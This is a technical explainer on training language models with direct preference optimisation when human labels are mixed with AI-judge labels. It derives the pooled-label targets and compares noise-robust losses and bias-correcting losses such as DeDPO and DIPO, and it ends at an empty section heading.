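# Mixing human and AI-judged preference labels in preference optimisation

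## Preference labels, AI judges and direct preference optimisation

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the one picked. The choice is called a human label if the labeller is a person, and a judge label if the labeller is another language model, known as an AI judge. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while judge labels are cheap, so developers often train on both. The human share of a training set is the fraction of its comparisons that have a human label.

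Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular way to do this training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to predict the labels and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. Its loss function does not depend on whether a person or an AI chose the preferred response, so the two kinds of label are very easy to mix and the consequences of mixing them are easy to overlook.

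### What a label records

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives two chatbots from early 2025 the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One poem is in rhyming couplets and closes with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other hardly rhymes, jokes about a three-second memory, and has the fish looking forward to fresh flakes and perhaps a castle. No fact determines which is better. A reader who likes metre will probably choose the first and one who likes the joke the second, and either might choose differently next week.

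The label records only which poem won. Some labelling interfaces collect more detail, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the answers to a winner and a loser before training.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from such choices, a training method needs some account of how they come about. The usual one is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference:

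$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO below uses this fact.

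Nobody observes $r$, so training estimates the rewards that would make the recorded choices most probable. This assumes a lot, as Lambert points out, because people's preferences change over time, depend on framing, can be circular when the choice is complicated, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number.

Mixing human and AI labels also makes it unclear whose preferences the reward $r$ should represent. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, write $g$ for the probability that a person prefers the first response and $\tilde g$ for the probability that the judge does. Ordinary preference training models only one such function.

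### The DPO loss

RLHF looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high reward without moving far from a fixed starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. Take the probability that the reference model gives each response, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

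$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The trouble is $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, which is a sum over every possible response and far too large to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by running the equation backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

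Two responses to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training comparisons. The index $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$, and $h_i$ compares, on a logarithmic scale, how likely the model in training is to write that response with how likely the reference model is. The loss falls when $h_w$ increases relative to $h_l$.

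In an invented example, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the winner by 2 and lowered that of the loser by 3. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, so the model implicitly gives the winner a 62% chance, and the loss on this pair is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start. If the label were reversed, the loss would be 0.97. DPO also weights each pair's update by the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite of the labelled order, which is 0.38 for the correctly labelled pair and 0.62 for the reversed one. A label that contradicts what the model has already learned therefore gets more weight than one that confirms it, whether the label is a valuable correction or a mistake.

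The lower the strength parameter $\beta$, the further the model has to move from the reference model to fit a given preference. If labellers would favour one response nine times in ten, an exact fit requires the odds of that response over the other to grow by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference model. This factor is 81 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1. The larger factor is more plausible than it may seem, because the probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of token probabilities, and small changes in each of them compound.

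The reference model is usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good responses. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the trained model close to the reference model. The learned reward is reliable only for text similar to what people compared, and a model trained to maximise reward without this constraint may produce only a few high-scoring answers. The second reason concerns response diversity, which is how much a model's responses differ from each other, either for one prompt or across prompts.

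Xia and colleagues point out that when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO can overfit the labels and in effect ignore the penalty for leaving the reference model. Most datasets have a single label per pair, so the loss treats the winner as always preferred, and it keeps falling on that pair however wide the gap between the two responses becomes. Azar and colleagues had addressed this weakness with a rival method in 2024.

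### How an AI judge produces a label

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to compare two responses. The prompt contains instructions, the user's request, and the two responses, marked A and B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a typical example, in which the judge must end with a letter in brackets, either A, B, or C for a tie. A script extracts this letter as the judge label.

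The judge may write out its reasoning before choosing a letter. Alternatively, the developer can ask for the letter immediately and read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text. If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.2, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a 75% preference for A. This carries more information than the letter alone, but people wouldn't necessarily choose A three times in four. Some judges instead score each response separately on a scale, and the developer compares the scores.

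Original DPO requires each pair of responses to have a labelled winner. If a developer instead has a 75% probability that response A is better than response B, they can round it to a win for A, or count the pair twice, with a weight of 0.75 for A winning and 0.25 for B winning.

The wording of an AI judge's prompt can change which method wins. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model, to summarise Reddit posts, using human labels that an earlier team had collected. They had GPT-4 score the results, then checked its judgements against people's. In one comparison, with 272 human responses, people preferred DPO's summaries to those of PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them only 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. With the simpler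 prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, which was enough to make PPO the winner.

The agreement rate, which is how often judge labels match human labels on the same pairs, did not reveal this. It was 70% with the simple prompt and 67% with the better one, a difference well within chance, and two people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Judge errors can be label noise, which is random regardless of what the responses look like, or judge bias, which consistently favours certain responses, for example longer ones, whichever comes first, or text like the judge's own. An agreement rate counts both kinds of error together, so two judges can have the same rate with very different proportions of noise and bias.

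### Three practices that share a name

"Mixing" human and judge labels can mean at least three things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The labeller's effect is easiest to isolate when the response pairs already exist and only the labeller changes. *Hybrid Preferences* (2025) does this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 instances with both human and model labels, and uses a routing method to select the pairs worth sending to people. Prompts and responses stay fixed, so any difference in the trained model comes from the labels. Pairs with both labels are also needed to calculate an agreement rate and for correction, which estimates the judge's error and removes it from the training loss.

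Developers can also add new pairs, in which models wrote the responses and a judge chose between them. The prompts, the style and quality of the responses, and the labels then all change together, so the judge may not be the cause if the trained model gets worse. Xia and colleagues treat this as a problem separate from judge bias. Their human labels may come from an outside dataset whose responses a different model generated, so they weight each human-labelled pair by how likely the model that generated the judge-labelled data would have been to produce it, relative to the model that did produce it. Some synthetic pairs don't need a judge. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lowercase and once without, and labelling the response that obeys the instruction as preferred.

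Finally, developers can use human labels only to guide the judge. They put some human-labelled comparisons into the judge's prompt, or fine-tune the judge on them, and the judge labels everything else. The resulting dataset contains no human labels, although people's choices have influenced every label in it. A written rubric is a weaker form of this, since it contains what people say they value but none of their actual choices.

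The simplest way to train on both human and AI-judged labels is to pool them, which means shuffling them together and treating them as one kind. Xia and colleagues warn that a few human labels in a large volume of judge labels generally do not correct the judge's biases, and that the mixture may even reinforce them.

### From human feedback to mixed sets

The modern line of work starts in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents on human comparisons. Over the next five years, OpenAI and Anthropic applied the method to summaries and then to chat assistants, using human labels. The Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues later used for DPO contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label marking the one a person preferred.

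Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced at the end of 2022, was an early and influential use of an AI judge in training. A model compared responses for harmlessness according to written principles. Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness, so the preference data already mixed human and AI labels.

Outside the large companies, cost was the main reason for using AI labels. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, much of the first batches is thrown away, and contracts often restrict the buyer from releasing the data. Cheap labels were of little use while AI judges were poor. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says synthetic data worked in this stage of training only once GPT-4-class models arrived in 2023. The most popular DPO datasets are now synthetic, and Lambert names UltraFeedback as the first of them.

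### Where UltraFeedback's labels come from

UltraFeedback's preference labels come from AI, but studies of mixed labels often use them as their "human" baseline. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) state the labels' source plainly in *UltraFeedback*, and their table of preference datasets lists the annotator as "AI".

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, answered each instruction. GPT-4 then read the four responses together, scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for every score. Pairing higher-scored with lower-scored responses yields 340,025 comparisons. The five human-labelled preference datasets in the paper's comparison table have about 266,000 in total, which helps explain why UltraFeedback became a default.

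The paper uses human judgements only to check GPT-4's. Three students compared 400 pairs, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from three other test sets, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, where chance would give 33%, and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another on between 54.7% and 58.1% of pairs, so GPT-4 matched a given student about as well as another student did. This agreement is respectable for a judge, but far from enough to make its labels interchangeable with a person's.

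Cui and colleagues also ran an early mixing experiment, using a reward model rather than DPO. They trained LLaMA2-13B on UltraFeedback alone, then on UltraFeedback plus three datasets of human preferences, one of which uses community votes as labels. Average accuracy at predicting human choices across four test sets rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came on test data from the three added datasets. On the fourth, WebGPT, which they didn't train on, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The extra human data seems to have taught the model about those datasets but not much about people in general. It also added new prompts and responses along with the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels themselves contributed.

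A proxy human label is a model's choice that stands in for a person's. UltraFeedback's labels are proxies wherever an experiment treats them as human. Proxies are acceptable in themselves, and Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to pick the winners in one test. Xia and colleagues say they use model-based proxies where human labels are unavailable. But a study that blends UltraFeedback's labels with a second AI judge's is varying the proportions of two AI judges, and the labels it counts as human come from GPT-4. If both judges favour long answers, the blend will hide that bias, and judge labels will look safer than they would alongside labels from people.

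## What theory says a model learns from pooled labels

Pooled training data doesn't record whether a person or an AI judge picked each winner. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, because it influences the labels but the model never receives it as input. Given enough data, a model trained with DPO exactly fits the average of the human and judge preferences, weighted by how many labels each source supplied.

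### The pooled average

Take one kind of comparison, say a concise answer $y_1$ against a long answer $y_2$ to a factual question. As before, $g$ is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$, and $\tilde g$ is the probability that the judge does. Let $\lambda$ be the human share. Over many such pairs, the fraction of labels that favour $y_1$ approaches

$$q = \lambda\, g + (1-\lambda)\, \tilde g$$

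Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the DPO loss as a weighted average of two losses, one for each possible winner. With $m = \beta(h_1 - h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, the loss on this kind of pair is

$$-q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(m) = q$. Solving for the two responses gives

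$$h_1 - h_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The left side is the margin, which is the change in the log-probability of $y_1$ over training minus the change for $y_2$. The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of $q$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below.

Suppose people prefer the concise answer 70% of the time, the judge prefers it 30% of the time, and humans supply 20% of the labels. The concise answer then wins in a fraction $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.38$ of the pooled labels, which gives log-odds of −0.49. Human labels alone would give +0.85. So the model learns to favour the long answer, although most people prefer the concise one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of the concise answer over the long one fall by a factor of about 130 relative to the reference model, whereas human labels alone would have raised them by a factor of about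 4,800.

Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, since it only estimates the 0.38 more precisely. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help either, because it rescales every margin without changing its sign. What does help is a larger human share. When people and the judge disagree about which response is better, the model learns the human order only if

$$\lambda > \frac{\tfrac12 - \tilde g}{g - \tilde g}$$

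In the example this threshold is one half, where the average is 0.5 and the model learns no preference. The threshold is lower when more people prefer the concise answer. If 90% of people prefer it and the judge stays at 30%, a human share above 33% is enough. A biased judge most easily overturns a preference held by a small majority. If only 55% of people prefer the concise answer and the judge prefers it 10% of the time, the human share has to exceed 89%.

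Strictly, $\lambda$ is the human share of the weight in the loss, which a developer can set separately from the number of labels. Counting each human label four times makes a 20% share act like 50%. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply DPO to image generators in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*. Their pooled loss is the average over human-labelled pairs plus the average over judge-labelled pairs, which gives the two sources equal weight whatever their sizes. Giving human labels extra weight also makes random errors in a small human set count for more.

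The human share of labels can also vary across a dataset. If people labelled only coding prompts, the human share is zero on all other prompts, even if it is 20% overall. There the model learns the judge's preferences, except where it generalises from the human labels on coding prompts.

### Noise shrinks a preference, bias can reverse it

If the judge instead copies people's preferences but flips 25% of its labels at random, it picks the concise answer $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ of the time. With the same 20% human share, the pooled average is 0.62 and the log-odds are +0.49. This is weaker than the +0.85 from human labels alone, but it has the right sign.

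This holds for label noise in general. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the pooled labels have been flipped at random, then

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\big(g - \tfrac12\big)$$

Here the judge flips a quarter of its labels and supplies 80% of the total, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the distance from one half shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. The sign does not change as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies in which 20% to 40% of preferences were incorrect or ambiguous, with both human and AI labellers, so the flip rates in this example are realistic.

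Noise still does harm because it shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a 70% preference keeps 58% of its log-odds, while a 99% preference keeps only 29%. The model therefore learns much too weak a preference against responses that almost everyone rejects.

Judge bias fits the same formula only if the flip rate varies with the responses. For the judge that favours long answers, the pooled average of 0.38 corresponds to flipping 80% of the human preferences on this kind of pair. On pairs of equal length, the rate might be zero.

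Bias can also exaggerate a preference people already have, which random flips never do. Suppose 55% of people prefer the longer of two stories and the judge prefers it 90% of the time. If humans supply 20% of the labels, the longer story wins 83% of the pooled comparisons, and the log-odds are about eight times those from human labels alone. The model ranks the stories correctly but moves much too far from the reference model. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite has a similar effect, which may affect response diversity.

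### Losses designed for noisy labels

Several variants of DPO are designed to limit the damage from wrong labels. They are attractive for pooled data because they need no extra human labels. Below, $L_+$ is the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and $L_-$ is the loss with the label reversed.

**Label smoothing** replaces the loss with a blend of the two:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_+ + \varepsilon\, L_-$$

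*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) attributes this version to a 2023 note by Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. It helps most on pairs with a single label, where plain DPO keeps widening the margin. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the smoothed target is an 80% preference instead of certainty, so the margin stops growing at $1.39/\beta$.

But smoothing doesn't undo any flips. Smoothing many labels of the same kind moves the target from $q$ to $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q)$, which is closer to one half. In the example with random noise, the noise had already lowered the target from people's actual preference of 0.70 to 0.62, and smoothing lowers it further to 0.57.

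**Robust DPO** is Chowdhury and colleagues' answer to this problem. It subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_+ - \varepsilon\, L_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaging over the possible flips of one true label shows why this works. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, which swaps $L_+$ and $L_-$. In the average, the terms containing the loss on the wrong label cancel, leaving $1-2\varepsilon$ times the loss on the true label, and the denominator removes that factor. The target becomes $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which turns 0.62 back into 0.70.

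Chowdhury and colleagues show that, at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs with clean ones. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times at 40%. The correction also depends on averaging over many similar pairs. On an isolated pair with one label, the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. The guarantee relies on an assumed bound on the size of the model's parameters.

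Robust DPO assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, which is below one half and known in advance. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune the rate by cross-validation. Applied to the pool with the biased judge, robust DPO with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 moves the target from 0.38 to 0.30, which is exactly the judge's own preference. The human labels in this pool have the same statistical effect as randomly flipping a fifth of the judge's labels, so the loss corrects for them as if they were noise.

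**Distributionally robust** methods avoid assuming a flip rate. Instead they assume that the true preferences lie within some distance of the recorded ones, and they train against the worst case inside that range. The method of Kim and colleagues, DPO-PRO, starts from a recorded probability $q$ and lets an imagined adversary shift it by up to

$$\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of the range. The adversary always moves the probability against the model's current preference. The best the model can do is aim for the point in the range closest to one half, so the target shrinks towards 0.5 and never crosses it. With $\rho$ at 0.01, 0.62 becomes 0.57 and 0.38 becomes 0.43. With $\rho$ at 0.1, both become 0.5, and the model learns nothing from either pool.

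DPO-PRO needs probabilities as labels and reduces to plain DPO on labels that record only a winner. In a pool where people pick winners and the judge reports probabilities, it would therefore hedge only the judge's labels. The hedge is smallest where the judge is most confident, so it would give little protection when the judge is confident but biased.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) propose another method, Dr. DPO, in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. It reweights the pairs by a factor proportional to $e^{-L_+/\beta'}$, where $\beta'$ controls the strength of the reweighting. Pairs on which the model disagrees with the label have a high loss and so lose weight. Wu, Xie and colleagues present this as protection against the worst case, but the formula selects the reweighting that makes the data easiest to fit.

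For one kind of pair, this amplifies the majority preference. When $\beta'$ is above 1, the log-odds are multiplied by $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$, and at the recommended default of 1 they diverge in the direction most labels favour. This helps when most labels are right, but with the biased judge, the votes for the concise answer lose weight, and these include 70% of the human labels.

The table gives each loss's target in the two examples, calculated from the formulas above. In both examples, people prefer the concise answer 70% of the time. DPO-PRO's entries assume that each label records the pooled probability.

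| Loss | Judge with random flips | Judge that favours long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Each method treats the two pools symmetrically, moving both targets towards 0.5 or both away from it. None of them moves 0.38 above 0.5. How well these losses work on real models with deliberately corrupted labels is a separate empirical question.

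### Why the pooled labels cannot reveal the bias

The obvious fix is to let the flip rate differ from pair to pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this with FA-DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip*. If the flip rate on the concise-versus-long pairs were known to be 80%, their loss would reverse the direction of training on those pairs and recover the 70% preference exactly.

The error rate is hard to learn from pooled labels alone. Suppose 38% of people in one population prefer the concise answer and no labels are wrong, while in another population 70% prefer it but the judge's bias has flipped 80% of the preferences. In both cases, 38% of the pooled labels favour the concise answer. Any method that uses only those labels will therefore train the same model for both populations, whatever its loss function, and that model will be wrong for at least one of them.

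FA-DPO avoids this problem by assumption. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the flip rates converges quickly if the model being trained already predicts the true preferences accurately. To get close to that starting point, they rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. This is sensible for scattered errors, but a preference for length is itself an easily learned general pattern, so the model would probably pick it up early in training too.

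The features that FA-DPO uses to predict flips are also unsuitable for this bias. They include the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which response is longer. The method can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ a lot, but it cannot represent a judge that errs only when people prefer the shorter response.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a related impossibility result for human labellers of several types, each with its own rewards. No method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. Most practical methods cannot even estimate how much the types differ unless the developer knows which labels came from the same person. A developer mixing human and judge labels usually has equivalent information about where each label came from, and loses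 it only by pooling the labels.

### Limits of the derivation

The calculation gives each kind of pair its own margin, which a real model cannot always do. With three responses, the margin of the first over the third must equal the margin of the first over the second plus the margin of the second over the third. Rewards in a Bradley-Terry model always satisfy this. But even if people and the judge each fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the average of the two models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model.

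In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of labeller gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. If the first type stands for people and the second for a judge, and each provides half the labels, the pooled log-odds are −0.01 for the first response over the second and +0.08 for the second over the third. Under a single set of rewards, the log-odds for the first over the third would be the sum of these, +0.07, but the pooled labels give +0.30. No set of rewards fits all three values, so DPO can only fit them approximately.

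Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning resolves conflicting labels by ranking responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. Their result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score. Shirali and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO when responses are ranked by how much training raises their probability relative to the reference model.

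This makes the result depend on which alternatives are in the dataset. In the example, raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes the winner from the judge's favourite to the people's, even though no one's preferences have changed. Collecting more data doesn't remove the effect. Adding synthetic pairs to a human dataset can therefore alter what the model learns about the original responses, even if every new label is correct.

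Such reversals can also arise with real survey data. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different groups of respondents from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, a different mix of alternatives would have changed the Borda ranking.

The theory also makes the strong assumption that data is plentiful. With one label per pair, the training data never includes a probability such as 0.38, so the model can learn the average only by generalising across similar pairs. If the human-labelled pairs look different from the rest, perhaps because another model wrote the responses, a flexible model can fit each source separately instead of averaging them. Training may also stop long before the margins reach their predicted values, which are large when $\beta$ is small.

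The margin fixes only the probability of one response relative to the other. According to *C2-DPO*, DPO in practice tends to lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. So a model can satisfy the formula on every training pair while shifting probability to responses that neither people nor the judge compared.

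## How human labels can correct a judge's bias

A developer who records which labels came from people can also have the judge label those pairs, at little extra cost. Each disagreement is a direct sample of the judge's error. With enough of these samples, the developer can estimate the error and subtract it from the training loss.

### The corrected loss

Pham and colleagues do this in DeDPO, or debiased DPO. They built it for image generators, but the loss works the same way for text. Suppose people have labelled $n$ pairs and another $N$ pairs have only a judge label, so the human share $\lambda$ is $n/(n+N)$. Let $z$ be 1 if the person preferred $y_1$ and 0 if they preferred $y_2$, and let $\hat z$ record the judge's choice in the same way. As before, $m = \beta(h_1 - h_2)$, and the DPO loss on a pair with target $t$ is $\ell(m,t) = -t\log\sigma(m) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-m)$. DeDPO minimises

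$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(m,\hat z) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big[\ell(m,z) - \ell(m,\hat z)\big]$$

The sum over all pairs uses the judge's label for every pair, including those that people also labelled. The bracketed correction adds the loss under the human label and subtracts the loss under the judge's label.

The correction is zero when the person and the judge agree, and linear in $m$ when they disagree, because $\ell(m,1) - \ell(m,0) = -m$. If people prefer $y_1$ with probability $g$ and the judge prefers it with probability $\tilde g$, the corrections average to $-(g - \tilde g)\,m$ over many similar pairs. Adding this average to the judge's loss replaces the target $\tilde g$ with exactly $g$, however inaccurate the judge is.

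The same loss can also be written as ordinary training with altered labels. Judge-only pairs keep the target $\hat z$, and human-labelled pairs get

$$t = \hat z + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(z - \hat z)$$

With a human share of 25%, $1/\lambda$ is 4. If the judge chose $y_2$ and the person chose $y_1$, the target is $0 + 4 = 4$. If the judge chose $y_1$ and the person chose $y_2$, it is $1 - 4 = -3$. These targets are not probabilities, but the loss can still be computed with them. At the start of training, when the margin $m$ is zero, the gradient with respect to $m$ is seven times as large for such a pair as for an ordinary label.

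In the earlier example of concise and long answers, people prefer the concise one 70% of the time, and the judge prefers it 30% of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs, 250 of them with human labels. On the 750 pairs labelled only by the judge, it chooses the concise answer 225 times. Suppose the labels on the other 250 are as follows.

| Person's choice | Judge's choice | Pairs | Target | Sum of targets |
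|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 65 | 1 | 65 |
| Concise | Long | 110 | 4 | 440 |
| Long | Concise | 10 | −3 | −30 |
| Long | Long | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The targets on the human-labelled pairs sum to 475. Adding the 225 gives 700 out of 1,000, which matches the human preference of 70%. Pooling the same labels would have given 40%. The number of disagreements can change without affecting this result, as long as people still choose the concise answer 175 times and the judge chooses it 75 times.

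In their training runs, Pham and colleagues used half human-labelled and half judge-only pairs in each batch. This lowers the amplification to 2 and the targets to 2 and −1, but each human-labelled pair is sampled more often, so the average still matches the human preference.

### Human labels from another source

DeDPO assumes that the human-labelled pairs are a random subset of all the pairs. This assumption fails when the human labels come from an outside dataset. If the developer's own model writes longer answers than that dataset contains, the judge's error on the dataset's pairs is a poor guide to its error on the model's pairs.

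DB-DPO, the method of Xia and colleagues, handles this with a weight on each correction:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge-only}} \ell(m,\hat z) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w\,\big[\ell(m,z) - \ell(m,\hat z)\big]$$

$$w = \frac{\pi_J(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_J(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_J$ is the model that wrote the judge-labelled responses, and $\pi_H$ is the source of the human-labelled ones. If $\pi_J$ is twice as likely as $\pi_H$ to write each response in a pair, the correction from that pair is multiplied by four. Human-labelled pairs that resemble the judge-labelled data therefore carry the most weight in the estimate of the judge's bias.

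Such ratios can become extreme with long text. If $\pi_J$ assigns each token 1.02 times the probability that $\pi_H$ does, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 50, and for a pair of them about 2,750. A few pairs could then determine the whole correction. The source $\pi_H$ may also be unknown, for example when people or several models wrote the responses. Xia and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

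The weights adjust only for differences in the responses. The analysis assumes that both datasets draw their prompts from the same distribution, so DB-DPO doesn't correct for differences in the prompts, such as when the human-labelled dataset is about cooking and the judge-labelled one is about code.

### Correction without the Bradley-Terry model

DeDPO and DB-DPO both keep the DPO loss, so they assume that each response has a single hidden reward. Xia and colleagues' other method, DIPO, drops this assumption. It builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed to address DPO's overfitting. IPO maximises the probability that a person prefers the trained model's response to the reference model's, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. That probability is defined even when preferences are circular and no set of rewards can fit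 them.

At each training step, DIPO writes one new response with the current model and two with the reference model, and the judge estimates how likely a person is to prefer the new one. The average of these estimates contains the judge's bias. DIPO subtracts an estimate of that bias taken from the human-labelled pairs, with the difference $\hat z - z$ on each pair weighted by

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_H(y_2 \mid x)}$$

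and a matching term with the two responses exchanged. The weight involves $\pi$, the model in training, so it changes at every step. DIPO therefore needs new responses and new judge calls throughout training, while DB-DPO works from a fixed dataset.

In practice, Xia and colleagues clip DIPO's weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, although their theorems use unclipped weights. Clipping keeps any single pair from dominating but removes part of the bias correction. They also propose a variant, DIPO+, that adds a term computed from human labels alone. At its default setting, this term doubles the preference part of the objective and leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Any improvement of DIPO+ over DIPO may therefore come partly from the penalty's smaller relative weight.

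DIPO takes its structure from DRPO, which Erhan Xu, Kai Ye and colleagues (a different group from the one behind FA-DPO) introduced in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025). Like DIPO, DRPO maximises the probability of beating the reference model. It starts from a model of people's preferences, which can be an outside judge or a model fitted to the data, and corrects its predictions with the observed labels. DRPO is doubly robust, meaning that the estimate converges to the truth if either the preference model or the reference model is right. Their errors affect the bias only through their product, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%.

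Xu and colleagues tested this property on completions of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's labels as a proxy for human ones. When they replaced the preference model with random numbers but kept the reference model correct, the error in the estimated win probability still fell substantially as they added comparisons. When both models were wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

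DeDPO has the same structure, but its other ingredient is the probability that a pair received a human label. A developer who picks pairs at random knows this probability exactly, which is why the judge can be arbitrarily bad. The theory also allows the probability to differ between pairs. The correction from a pair with a 10% chance of selection is multiplied by ten, so the developer can still target particular pairs for labelling if they record each pair's chance of selection.

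### What the theorems guarantee

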